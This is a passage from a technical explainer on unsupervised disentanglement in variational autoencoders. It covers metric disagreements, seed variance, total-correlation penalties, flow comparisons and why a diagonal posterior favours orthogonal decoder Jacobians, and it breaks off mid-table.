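| MIG | For each factor, the gap between the two latent variables with the most information about it |
| SAP | For each factor, the gap between the two latent variables that predict it best |
| DCI Disentanglement | Whether each latent variable helps to predict only one factor |
| Modularity | Whether each latent variable has mutual information with only one factor |

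(FactorVAE is the name of both a training method and a score, and the two are separate.)

The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently the best. Locatello and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in scores the method and regularization strength explained. Averaged over datasets and metrics, the method alone explained 37%, and the two together explained 59%. They attributed the remaining 41% to the random seed. On Cars3D, a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

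The averages hide large differences between datasets. For MIG, the variance divides as follows:

| Dataset | Method | Added by strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| dSprites, random colours | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| dSprites | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 3DShapes | 20% | 39% | 41% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| dSprites, noisy background | 11% | 18% | 71% |

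These percentages depend on which models were in the experiment. A wider range of strengths would probably have produced more bad settings and made the seed look less important. A large share for the method doesn't mean that any method worked well, because one method doing poorly, as AnnealedVAE did on the *Scream* images, can be enough to produce it.

The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, calculated the scores twice from 10,000 images and got similar results. This suggests that the seed's share of the variation in scores reflects real differences between runs, not noisy scoring.

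A subtler problem is that each score is based on only one description of the factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, trained 5,400 models, again with 50 seeds per setting, and proposed a way to choose good runs without labels. They attribute much of the variation between seeds to real differences in quality, but some of it to the scores. For example, a code could reasonably store colour as hue and saturation or as amounts of red, green and blue, but a score based on one description will be lower for a code that uses the other. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model failed to recover the factors than a high score is that it succeeded.

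### Do the scores agree?

In the original experiment, every score except Modularity tended to rank the models similarly. The agreement was strong on dSprites and on its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mild on the other datasets. The BetaVAE score agreed most closely with the FactorVAE score, and MIG with DCI Disentanglement.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* examined the disagreements between metrics more closely. Two of its models, both trained on 3DShapes, looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one latent variable at a time. One scored higher than the other on MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but lower on DCI Disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94).

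MIG and DCI Disentanglement can disagree because MIG falls when a factor is spread over several latent variables, but not when one latent variable holds several factors. An extreme case is the earlier disc with two positions (*p* = ±1) and two sizes (*s* = ±1). If z<sub>1</sub> = *p* + 2*s* and z<sub>2</sub> is always zero, the four discs have z<sub>1</sub> values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so z<sub>1</sub> determines both factors and z<sub>2</sub> holds no information about either. MIG is 1, its maximum, even though the factors have not been separated. DCI Disentanglement is 0, because z<sub>1</sub> is equally important for predicting both factors.

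Rankings also depend on how a score estimates the relationship between factors and latent variables. The journal version tried decision trees, mutual information and linear classifiers on the same models and got different rankings. It recommends the DCI calculation, ideally with both decision trees and mutual information. Papers that report a single score may therefore disagree about which method is better, even if they train identical models.

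### Do good settings carry over?

Locatello and colleagues tested whether good settings found on a labelled dataset could be reused, as someone with unlabelled images might hope to do. They picked the setting that did best for one combination of dataset, score and seed, then compared a model trained with that setting and a different seed against a randomly chosen model. They repeated this comparison 10,000 times. The journal version repeated the test after adding a seventh score and an eighth dataset, MPI3D, which consists of real images of a robotic arm, for a total of more than 14,000 models.

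| Where the chosen setting was applied | At least as good as a random model, original | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

A useless selection method would pick a model that beats a random one about 50% of the time. Tuning the settings is worthwhile when labels are available for the dataset, but even then the tuned model loses to a random one almost a fifth of the time. When settings tuned on one dataset are used on another, the advantage nearly disappears. Settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version, which contain the same shapes in the same positions.

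The main result is the same in the journal version, including the 37% and 59% of variance explained. Both versions used mostly synthetic images with independent, evenly distributed factors, and neither varied the network, the optimiser or the number of latent variables. Independent factors are a favourable case, so VAEs are probably at least as unreliable on messier data. But a different network might have been more consistent.

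### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons still show a large spread between runs. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) repeated its attribute-separation experiments with ten seeds. Its own method had a DCI score of 0.84 ± 0.11 on 3DShapes. It lists FactorVAE at 0.61 ± 0.08 and β-TCVAE at 0.61 ± 0.11, so the difference between these two older methods is much smaller than the spread between runs of either one. How successful a method appears also depends on the metric. On Cars3D, the same table gives FactorVAE a FactorVAE score of 0.91 but a DCI score of only 0.16.

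*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) found a similar conflict on dSprites. Going from an ordinary VAE to a β-VAE with β = 4 raised the FactorVAE score from 0.75 to 0.85 but lowered the BetaVAE score from 0.57 to 0.51. Higgins and colleagues saw the BetaVAE score rise from 62% to 99% with the same β on the same dataset. The two studies used different networks and scoring details, and Shi's results come from a single seed, so the conflict could come from the setup or from chance.

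Training several seeds helps only if the results for all of them are reported, because the best seed can score far above a typical run. If β-TCVAE's DCI scores on 3DShapes follow a bell curve with mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.11, the best of ten runs would score about 0.8 on average, but someone who trained one model would still expect 0.61. Picking the run with the best reconstruction doesn't guarantee the best disentanglement, since Higgins and colleagues found that the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes. Locatello and colleagues point out that one good run shows that a good model exists but doesn't help anyone find it.

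Repeatability can also be measured without knowing the true factors, by checking whether the same features appear in several runs. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) did this on CelebA and found that tuned variants of β-VAE reproduced at most 16 features across seeds. Ordinary normalizing flows, which are invertible networks trained by exact maximum likelihood, reproduced none, as the rotation argument predicts for a model with a Gaussian prior and nothing else to fix its axes. With an added penalty that pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian towards orthogonality, the flows reproduced up to 150.

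A feature can recur in every run without matching anything a person would name, and flows differ from VAEs in more than their objective. Still, 16 repeatable features are hard to explain if VAE training is equally likely to produce any rotation of the code. Training seems to favor some rotations, but too weakly to determine every axis, perhaps because different starting points can lead to different solutions.

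## Does the pressure towards independent latents explain it?

The most common explanation for why VAEs recover factors is that training pushes the latent variables towards independence. The latent variables are independent under the prior, and the penalty pulls the codes towards the prior. The factors in the test datasets are independent too, so it seems natural for each latent variable to encode one factor. A related explanation is based on the limited amount of information a code can carry.

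### Limited information

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent variable as a noisy channel from the encoder to the decoder. To send more information, the encoder has to spread the means for different images further apart or reduce the noise, and either change raises the penalty. The average penalty is an upper limit on the information in the code, so a large β heavily penalises sending information.

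When training heavily penalises the information in the codes, the distributions of codes for different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong image. This adds little to the reconstruction error if images with neighbouring codes look alike. Burgess and colleagues tested this idea on pictures of a blurry dot in different places. An ordinary VAE spread the dot's two coordinates over four latent variables, and at some points a small change in the code made the dot jump. With β = 150, the model used only two latent variables, and small changes in either one moved the dot slightly.

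Rotating the whole code keeps similar images close together, so closeness alone does not determine the axes. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some factors improve the reconstruction more than others. In dSprites, drawing a shape a few pixels from its true position makes the reconstruction match poorly, so position is worth encoding first. They gave a network the true factors, each with its own adjustable noise, and gradually raised the total information allowed from 0.5 to 25 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the network encoded only position, split equally between horizontal and vertical. It began encoding scale at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right orientation by 23.8.

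This experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding. It doesn't show that a VAE would separate the factors, because the network received them already separated. Burgess and colleagues attribute the separation to the diagonal posterior, which can give two factors different precision only if they are in different latent variables. This doesn't explain why a VAE would separate horizontal from vertical position, because the two received equal precision.

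Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion with algebra. They showed that with a Gaussian prior and encoder, and apart from a rescaling of the code, the β-VAE objective is equivalent to

$$\text{ELBO}(x) + \frac{\beta - 1}{2}\log\det\Sigma(x),$$

where Σ(*x*) is the covariance matrix of the encoder's noise. Raising β thus rewards noisier codes but, by the earlier rotation argument, favours no particular axes unless something restricts Σ(*x*). On dSprites, Mathieu and colleagues trained 100 networks per setting and found that raising β didn't improve the FactorVAE score at all, in contrast to the large gain on the BetaVAE score that Higgins and colleagues reported.

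### Splitting the penalty

The independence explanation becomes more precise when the penalty is averaged over the whole dataset. Let *q*(*z*) be the distribution of codes obtained by picking a training image at random and encoding it with noise. Chen and colleagues added and subtracted log *q*(*z*) and the logarithm of ∏<sub>j</sub> *q*(z<sub>j</sub>) inside the average penalty, which splits it into three terms:

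$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

- The mutual information *I*(*x*; *z*) measures how much a code reveals about which image produced it.
- The total correlation measures how far the latent variables are from being independent across the dataset.
- The per-dimension term measures how far each latent variable's own distribution is from the standard Gaussian.

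Chen and colleagues argue that β-VAE works because it puts extra weight on total correlation. A Gaussian example shows a problem with this argument. If the codes have a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix *C*, their total correlation has a simple formula, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses:

$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\log\prod_j C_{jj} - \log\det C\Big)$$

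Suppose two latent variables each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Rotating them by 45 degrees removes the correlation but changes their variances to 1.8 and 0.2.

| Distribution of codes | Total correlation | Per-dimension term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances 1 and 1, correlation 0.8 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| The same codes rotated by 45° | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Round Gaussian cloud, in any orientation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

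The rotation removes all the total correlation, but the per-dimension term rises by the same amount. This always happens with a round Gaussian prior, because the two terms sum to the divergence between *q*(*z*) and the prior, which rotation doesn't change. Rotation doesn't change the mutual information either. So β-VAE's penalty on total correlation can't determine the orientation when the encoder can freely rotate its clouds of codes.

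Putting extra weight on total correlation alone breaks this tie. With a weight of 6 on total correlation and 1 on the per-dimension term, the penalty is 3.1 for the first code in the table and still 0.51 for the second. But the tie returns when the codes form a round Gaussian cloud, which is the distribution that has the lowest penalty.

### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues introduced, multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two terms at their ordinary weight. FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, subtracts an extra γ times the total correlation from the ordinary ELBO. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ. Both methods aim to encourage independence without charging more for information, since a code with too little information can't reconstruct the images or represent their factors.

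Calculating total correlation exactly would require comparing each code with every image in the dataset. β-TCVAE estimates it from each training batch with a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no extra network. FactorVAE trains a second network, called a discriminator:

1. The program encodes a batch of images and draws a noisy code for each.
2. It makes a second batch by shuffling each latent variable separately, so that one image's z<sub>1</sub> may be paired with another's z<sub>2</sub>. This removes the dependence between latent variables but keeps the distribution of each one.
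3. The discriminator learns to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones.
4. The program estimates the total correlation from the discriminator's outputs and adjusts the encoder to reduce it.

On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average score on the FactorVAE metric was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE, at about the same reconstruction error. On 3DShapes, the two methods' best averages were similar, but FactorVAE reconstructed the images slightly better. Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared, though about half its runs could still score poorly.

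When the results for each value of β were averaged over 40 seeds, β-TCVAE settings with lower total correlation had much higher MIG, but the relationship was weaker for β-VAE. At the same total correlation, β-TCVAE was generally more disentangled. These results support penalising total correlation during training, but they also mean that total correlation alone doesn't determine how disentangled a code is.

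### Independent codes can still be mixed

If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the latents are perfectly independent and total correlation is zero, but the code contains no factors. Kim and Mnih therefore call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. Requiring good reconstructions rules out this empty code, but not the rotated Gaussian code or the entangled disc code from the impossibility theorem. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) explains that independence is not sufficient because it is a property of the code alone, whereas disentanglement also concerns how the code relates to the data.

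Changing the prior provides some evidence that symmetry matters more than independence. Mathieu and colleagues gave the latent variables different prior variances, which makes the prior elliptical instead of round and so gives it preferred axes. Disentanglement on dSprites improved at a given reconstruction error, and it improved further when the model learned the variances. The latent variables are independent under both priors, so independence can't explain the difference.

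The penalty also acts on noisy codes, but researchers usually use the encoder's means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of the noisy codes but generally raised that of the means. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly. Noise can hide dependence between the means. For example, two latent variables might share the same mean on each image, 0.1 for half the images and −0.1 for the rest, and each have independent noise with variance 0.99. Their means would be perfectly correlated, but the noisy codes would have a correlation of only 0.01.

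When the factors themselves are dependent, as height and foot size are across people, the pressure towards independence should work against recovery. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a disentangled model can't reach the best possible likelihood. Chen and colleagues tested β-TCVAE on 3D faces whose two pose angles were correlated in some versions of the dataset. Disentangled runs became less common when the sampling was biased, but they still occurred in every version, which independence alone doesn't explain.

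### Normalizing flows

If independence were enough, normalizing flows should disentangle as well. Because a flow is invertible, each observation has exactly one code, and the log-likelihood has an exact formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

Maximising this likelihood over the data is equivalent to minimising the divergence between *q*(*z*) and the prior. With an independent prior, that divergence is the total correlation plus the per-dimension term, so flows are under the same pressure towards independence as VAEs. But ordinary flows don't usually produce disentangled codes, as Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*.

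They compared several models on synthetic data with six independent factors:

| Model | MIG | DCI Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| VAE | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.17 |
| Flow with a penalty for non-orthogonal Jacobian columns | 0.61 ± 0.14 | 0.89 ± 0.13 |

The data-generating functions had orthogonal Jacobian columns, which gave the last model an advantage. But the ordinary flow fitted the data about as well as the penalised one, so a failure to learn the distribution doesn't explain its low scores.

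Flows and VAEs differ in other ways too. A flow adds no noise to the code, and its code has as many dimensions as its input, so it doesn't have to compress anything. The comparison therefore shows that pressure towards independence isn't sufficient, but it can't identify what else about VAEs matters.

### Replacing the diagonal posterior

Simon and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the diagonal Gaussian posterior of a β-VAE with a flow, so that each image's cloud of codes could tilt or bend. They left the objective (including its total correlation term), the rest of the architecture and the training procedure unchanged. Average scores fell on both datasets. If independence were responsible for disentanglement, they should have risen, because a flexible posterior can match the prior better. The table shows the results over ten seeds, along with those for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE.

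| Dataset and score | β-VAE | β-VAE with flow posterior | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.07 | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| dSprites, DCI Disentanglement | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.09 |
| dSprites, FactorVAE score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.12 |
| 3DShapes, MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.24 |
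| 3DShapes, DCI Disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.30 |
| 3DShapes, FactorVAE score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.87 ± 0.14 |

If the ± values are standard deviations, the fall in DCI on 3DShapes is about 3.6 times its standard error, and the fall in MIG on dSprites is about 2.7 times its standard error. These two falls are unlikely to be due to chance, though the small fall in the FactorVAE score on dSprites could be.

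The model with the flow posterior seems to have kept much of the information about the factors in its code while mixing them across latent variables. A loss of information can also cause low MIG, but the model still had a BetaVAE score of 0.80 on 3DShapes, where guessing among six factors would give about 0.17.

However, the swap may have changed more than the orientation of the clouds. Mathieu and colleagues warn that when the encoder uses a flow, the amount of information in a code is no longer a good measure of how far different images' clouds overlap. A flexible cloud could bend around its neighbours, which would weaken the pressure to keep similar images together. The flow posterior might also need a different β or be harder to train. A bent cloud's mean can lie outside the cloud, so it is less clear which point should represent the image when calculating the scores.

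A Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix would make a cleaner comparison, because it can be tilted relative to the latent axes but not curved. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the form of the posterior matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pressure towards independent latents is the whole explanation.

### What the independence penalty adds

The same table suggests that extra pressure towards independence can help when the posterior is diagonal. On dSprites, β-TCVAE beat β-VAE on MIG and DCI by more than twice the standard error. On 3DShapes, the differences between the two were small compared with the variation between seeds. Locatello and colleagues found no method that was consistently best, so the extra pressure probably helps in some settings, but not reliably.

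Part of the benefit may come from keeping more information in the code. β-VAE penalizes information more heavily along with dependence between latents, while β-TCVAE increases only the penalty on dependence. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE learned two properties that β-VAE missed, the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. Chen and colleagues suggest that such subtle properties require a code with more information. Removing the information penalty entirely made no significant difference to their results, so avoiding a very high penalty may be enough.

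The total correlation term may also influence which features a single latent variable represents. In *Disentangling Granularity*, Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025) divide the latent variables into groups of equal size and penalise dependence between groups but not within them. They call the relative size of the groups the "disentangling granularity". With 12 latent variables, the allowed group sizes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A group size of 1 gives β-TCVAE, which therefore has the finest granularity.

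Chen, Xiang and Wang trained more than 100,000 models with different group sizes and network capacities. As capacity increased, the group size with the best ELBO fell and then rose. They interpret this to mean that small networks need several latent variables to hold one complete feature, whereas large networks learn features too complex for one latent variable with a simple distribution. They judged from generated images that small groups tended to capture simple features and large groups complex ones.

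Some of the improvement in ELBO is unsurprising, because larger groups remove part of an extra penalty. The new method also had a higher average MIG than the older ones, with more variation between runs, but it used 16 latent variables in pairs, while most of the older models had eight. The grouped penalty helps even less with choosing axes, because latent variables within a group can mix freely without changing it. Granularity is better evidence that independence affects how much a latent variable represents than that it determines the variable's direction.

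In the earlier example of a disc whose position *p* and size *s* each take two values, the aligned code (*p*, *s*) has no total correlation, the partly mixed code (*p*, *p* + *s*) has 0.5 bits, and the rotated code (*p* + *s*, *s* − *p*) has 1 bit. An independence penalty would favour the aligned code over the other two. But the code (*p*, *ps*) also has no total correlation, even though it fails to separate the factors. The penalty can therefore rule out codes that store the same information twice, but it can't explain why a model learns the aligned code rather than another independent one. The diagonal posterior is the better candidate explanation, given how far the scores fell when Simon and colleagues removed it.

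## How does the noise a VAE adds choose its latent axes?

The noise that a VAE adds to its codes makes the decoder's output vary, which raises the reconstruction error. The size of the increase depends on the orientation of the latent space, because an encoder with a diagonal posterior can scale the noise along each latent axis but can't rotate it. Rolínek and colleagues found that, in a simplified version of the VAE objective, the increase is smallest when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal. They call this an accident because people usually choose a diagonal posterior for convenience.

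### Active and passive latent variables

The first simplification, to the penalty term, is possible because the latent variables in a trained VAE tend to fall into two groups. Active variables have little noise (σ<sub>j</sub>² is far below 1). Passive variables have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 for every image, and the decoder does not use them. Rolínek and colleagues call this the polarised regime.

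In this regime the passive latent variables add nothing to the penalty. For the active ones, σ<sub>j</sub>² is tiny compared with −log σ<sub>j</sub>², so it can be dropped:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\big(\mu_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

For a latent variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this changes the penalty only from 2.308 to 2.303. Rolínek and colleagues also checked the approximation in real training runs. In β-VAEs with ten latent variables, it stayed within 3% of the true penalty for the last 90.6% of training on dSprites and for at least the last 96.7% on four other datasets.

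### How noise affects the reconstruction

The reconstruction error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{Dec}(z) - x\|^2 = \|\mathrm{Dec}(\mu) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{Dec}(z) - \mathrm{Dec}(\mu)\|^2$$

The first part is the error that would remain without noise, and the second is the extra error that the noise causes. The split is exact if the noisy outputs average to the noiseless one. This is always true for a linear decoder and roughly true for a nonlinear one when the noise is small.

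A plain autoencoder minimises only the first part, which doesn't change if the encoder rotates the code and the decoder rotates it back. Any preference for particular axes therefore has to come from the second part. For small noise ε, the decoder behaves almost like its Jacobian *J*, so the output moves by about *J*ε. Each pixel moves by a weighted sum of the noise in the different latent variables. Because the noise is independent across latent variables, the variances simply add up. Summing over all pixels gives

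$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_j \|c_j\|^2\,\sigma_j^2,$$

where *c*<sub>j</sub> is column *j* of the Jacobian. A long column means that the latent variable has a large effect on the image, so noise in that variable does more damage.

### Dividing a fixed amount of precision

The encoder could remove this extra error by reducing the noise to zero, but the penalty would grow without limit. Rolínek and colleagues therefore hold the penalty constant and ask how to distribute the noise. Rotating the code doesn't change the sum of the μ<sub>j</sub>², so if the penalty is constant, the sum of −log σ<sub>j</sub>² is too. They describe this sum as a precision budget and compare −log σ<sub>j</sub> to the number of significant digits in a measurement. With two latent variables, halving the noise variance of one requires doubling that of the other.

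The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives the best division. It states that the average of several non-negative numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean, and that the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. For *d* active latent variables,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2 \;\ge\; d\,\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{d}\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/d}.$$

The extra error is therefore smallest when every latent variable contributes equally to it, so σ<sub>j</sub> is inversely proportional to the length of column *j*. The budget fixes the product of the variances, so only a smaller product of column lengths can reduce the error further.

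### Why the columns become orthogonal

Rotating the code changes the columns and their lengths. With two latent variables, the columns are two sides of a parallelogram, which is the image of a unit square in the latent space. Its area is ‖*c*<sub>1</sub>‖ ‖*c*<sub>2</sub>‖ sin φ, where φ is the angle between the columns. Rotation doesn't change this area, so the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are at right angles (sin φ = 1).

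Hadamard's inequality extends this to any number of columns. The product of the columns' lengths is at least the volume they span, and the two are equal only if the columns are orthogonal. The volume is the product of the Jacobian's singular values, which rotating the code doesn't change.

Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two latent variables and three outputs. The decoder's columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3, so the extra error is 50σ<sub>1</sub>² + 3σ<sub>2</sub>². If the product of the two noise variances is 1, the best choice is σ<sub>1</sub>² = 0.24 and σ<sub>2</sub>² = 4.08. Each latent variable then contributes about 12.2, for a total of 2√150, or about 24.5. (A product of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. A smaller product would reduce every error in the table below by the same factor.)

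They then rotate the code by 45 degrees and have the decoder undo the rotation, which more than doubles the error, to about 52.4. The original orientation isn't quite the best, because the decoder's columns meet at 109 degrees. Rotating the code by about 5 degrees from that orientation makes the columns orthogonal and lowers the error to 2√134, or about 23.2.

| Orientation of the code | Angle between columns | Squared column lengths | Best noise variances | Extra error |
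|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 109° | 50 and 3 | 0.24 and 4.08 | 24.5 |
| Rotated by 45° | 26° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 0.86 and 1.16 | 52.4 |
| Rotated by about 5° | 90° | 50.3 and 2.7 | 0.23 and 4.35 | 23.2 |

In the 45-degree version, both latent variables strongly affect the output, so the encoder has to represent both precisely. In the best version, one latent variable has most of the effect, so the encoder can represent the other less precisely. PCA similarly puts as much variance as possible into its first direction.

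The preference disappears if the encoder can add correlated noise. For the 45-degree decoder, noise with variances 1.94 and 2.63 and a correlation of −0.90 uses the same precision budget and brings the error back to 23.2. An encoder with a full covariance matrix could reach this minimum in any orientation, whereas one with a diagonal posterior needs the decoder's columns to be orthogonal.

The theorem of Rolínek and colleagues covers a whole dataset, with a separate Jacobian for each image. It lets the noise variances and the rotation at each image vary while holding the total penalty constant. At every minimum, the columns of every Jacobian are orthogonal. The optimisation can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum, because if two columns aren't orthogonal, a slight rotation of those two latent variables reduces the error. The result holds for any β that produces the polarised regime.

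### The linear case

With a linear decoder, the same conclusion follows without approximating the penalty or the decoder. Probabilistic PCA is a model in which standard Gaussian codes pass through a matrix *W* and each pixel then receives independent Gaussian noise of variance τ². The matrices that maximise the likelihood are

$$W = U(\Lambda - \tau^2 I)^{1/2}R,$$

where the columns of *U* are the leading principal directions of the data, the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances λ<sub>j</sub> along them, and *R* is any rotation. The likelihood thus determines the directions and how far to stretch along each of them, but it doesn't determine which mixture of them each latent variable controls.

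The exact posterior does depend on *R*. Its covariance matrix is τ²*R*<sup>⊤</sup>Λ<sup>−1</sup>*R*. Allen (2026) explains in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* that if the variances in Λ all differ, this matrix is diagonal only when *R* merely reorders or flips the axes. An encoder with a diagonal posterior can match the exact posterior only in that case. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that when the ELBO of a linear VAE is at its maximum, the decoder's columns are scaled copies of the principal directions.

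For example, take the earlier decoder with columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) and pixel noise of variance 0.25. The exact posterior has variances of about 0.06 and 0.20 and no correlation, so a diagonal encoder can match it and the ELBO equals log *p*(*x*). After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.13 and the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.55. By a formula in Lucas and colleagues' proof, the best diagonal encoder then leaves the ELBO 0.18 nats below log *p*(*x*) for every image. Training on the ELBO therefore favours the first orientation.

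Lucas and colleagues also proved that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of probabilistic PCA. If the columns aren't orthogonal, a small rotation can always raise the ELBO by bringing the exact posterior closer to diagonal. When they trained linear VAEs on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the final ELBOs were nearly equal to the maximum likelihood of probabilistic PCA. But they warn that the guarantee about local maxima doesn't generally extend to deeper encoders, even with a linear decoder.

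Allen trained linear VAEs with diagonal and with full posteriors. Both kinds fitted the data, but only the diagonal ones aligned their latent variables with the independent components. The diagonal ones also trained more slowly, because only a few orientations were acceptable for them, while any rotation was acceptable with a full posterior. A difference as small as 0.18 nats could take a long time to affect training, especially when improving the reconstruction offers much larger gains.

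### Which latent variables become active

Probabilistic PCA also shows roughly where the polarised regime comes from. In an aligned code, the posterior variance of latent variable *j* is τ²/λ<sub>j</sub>. If the data vary much more than the pixel noise along a direction, the matching latent variable is precise. If λ<sub>j</sub> is below τ², the model does better to treat that variation as noise and leave the latent variable unused. The change between these cases is gradual. For example, when λ<sub>j</sub> = 1.5τ², the posterior variance is 0.67, and the latent variable is neither active nor passive by Rolínek and colleagues' definition.

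In a Gaussian VAE, multiplying the penalty by β has the same effect as multiplying τ² by β, apart from the scale of the objective. A larger β therefore tends to switch off more latent variables, starting with those that explain the least variance.

Lucas and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep VAEs with 200 latent variables trained on MNIST. When they fixed τ² at 10, about 90% of the latent variables stayed extremely close to the prior for at least 99% of the images. The share fell to 27% at τ² = 1 and 3% at τ² = 0.1. The relationship was less regular on CelebA, where the share was 81% at τ² = 10, 3% at 1 and 33% at 0.1. The linear model is therefore only a rough guide to which latent variables a deep network uses.

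### From orthogonal columns to principal components

Orthogonality alone doesn't make a linear VAE equivalent to PCA. Zietlow and colleagues, who include all three researchers who wrote the 2019 paper, call that paper's argument "technically incomplete" on this point. The argument shows that the latent variables follow orthogonal directions in the space of images, but there are many sets of orthogonal directions, and PCA picks a specific one.

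Suppose the reconstructions form an elliptical cloud with variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. One code uses those two directions. Another uses the two diagonals, which are also at right angles, and rescales its latent variables to variance 1. The second code isn't a rotation of the first, because its latent variables have a correlation of 0.6. Both decoders have orthogonal columns and produce the same reconstructions.

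| Directions of the two latent variables | Squared column lengths | Extra error when the noise variances multiply to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical (PCA) | 4 and 1 | 4 |
| The two diagonals | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |

Again, the noise causes less error when the decoder's columns are unequal. Zietlow and colleagues proved for linear models in general that the decoder with the smallest extra error uses exactly the principal directions. Their proof holds the reconstructions fixed, assumes that the noise variances differ between latent variables, and requires each active latent variable to have unit variance across the dataset, which they show minimises the penalty.

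A nonlinear VAE can choose different axes from PCA because its noise reaches only a small region around each code. Zietlow and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of points made up of many small clusters, where the axes of the clusters point in different directions from those of the whole cloud. A linear VAE followed the axes of the whole cloud, as PCA does, while a nonlinear VAE followed those of the clusters. Small local changes to a dataset might therefore change which latent variables a VAE learns. Zietlow and colleagues later used this to alter datasets so that VAEs do badly on them.

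Sorting latent variables from least to most noisy gives a nonlinear counterpart to the order of principal components. Rolínek and colleagues did this for a β-VAE trained on CelebA. Applying PCA directly to photographs of faces mostly yields patterns of light and shade, but the first five latent variables of the β-VAE also captured semantic features.

### When the variances are equal

If a decoder stretches two directions equally, its columns can remain orthogonal however the code is rotated within those directions. Such a rotation changes neither the column lengths nor the extra error. In probabilistic PCA, the corresponding part of Λ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the exact posterior is diagonal under any such rotation.

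To test this, Rolínek and colleagues drew two independent factors uniformly from a square and mapped them linearly into three dimensions. They stretched one factor by different amounts and trained linear β-VAEs on the resulting data. Their disentanglement score resembles MIG, but instead of mutual information it uses how well each latent variable predicts a factor. Distance to orthogonality measures how far the latent variables are from the Jacobian's axes of stretching, with 0 meaning perfect alignment.

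| Scale of one factor relative to the other | Disentanglement | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |
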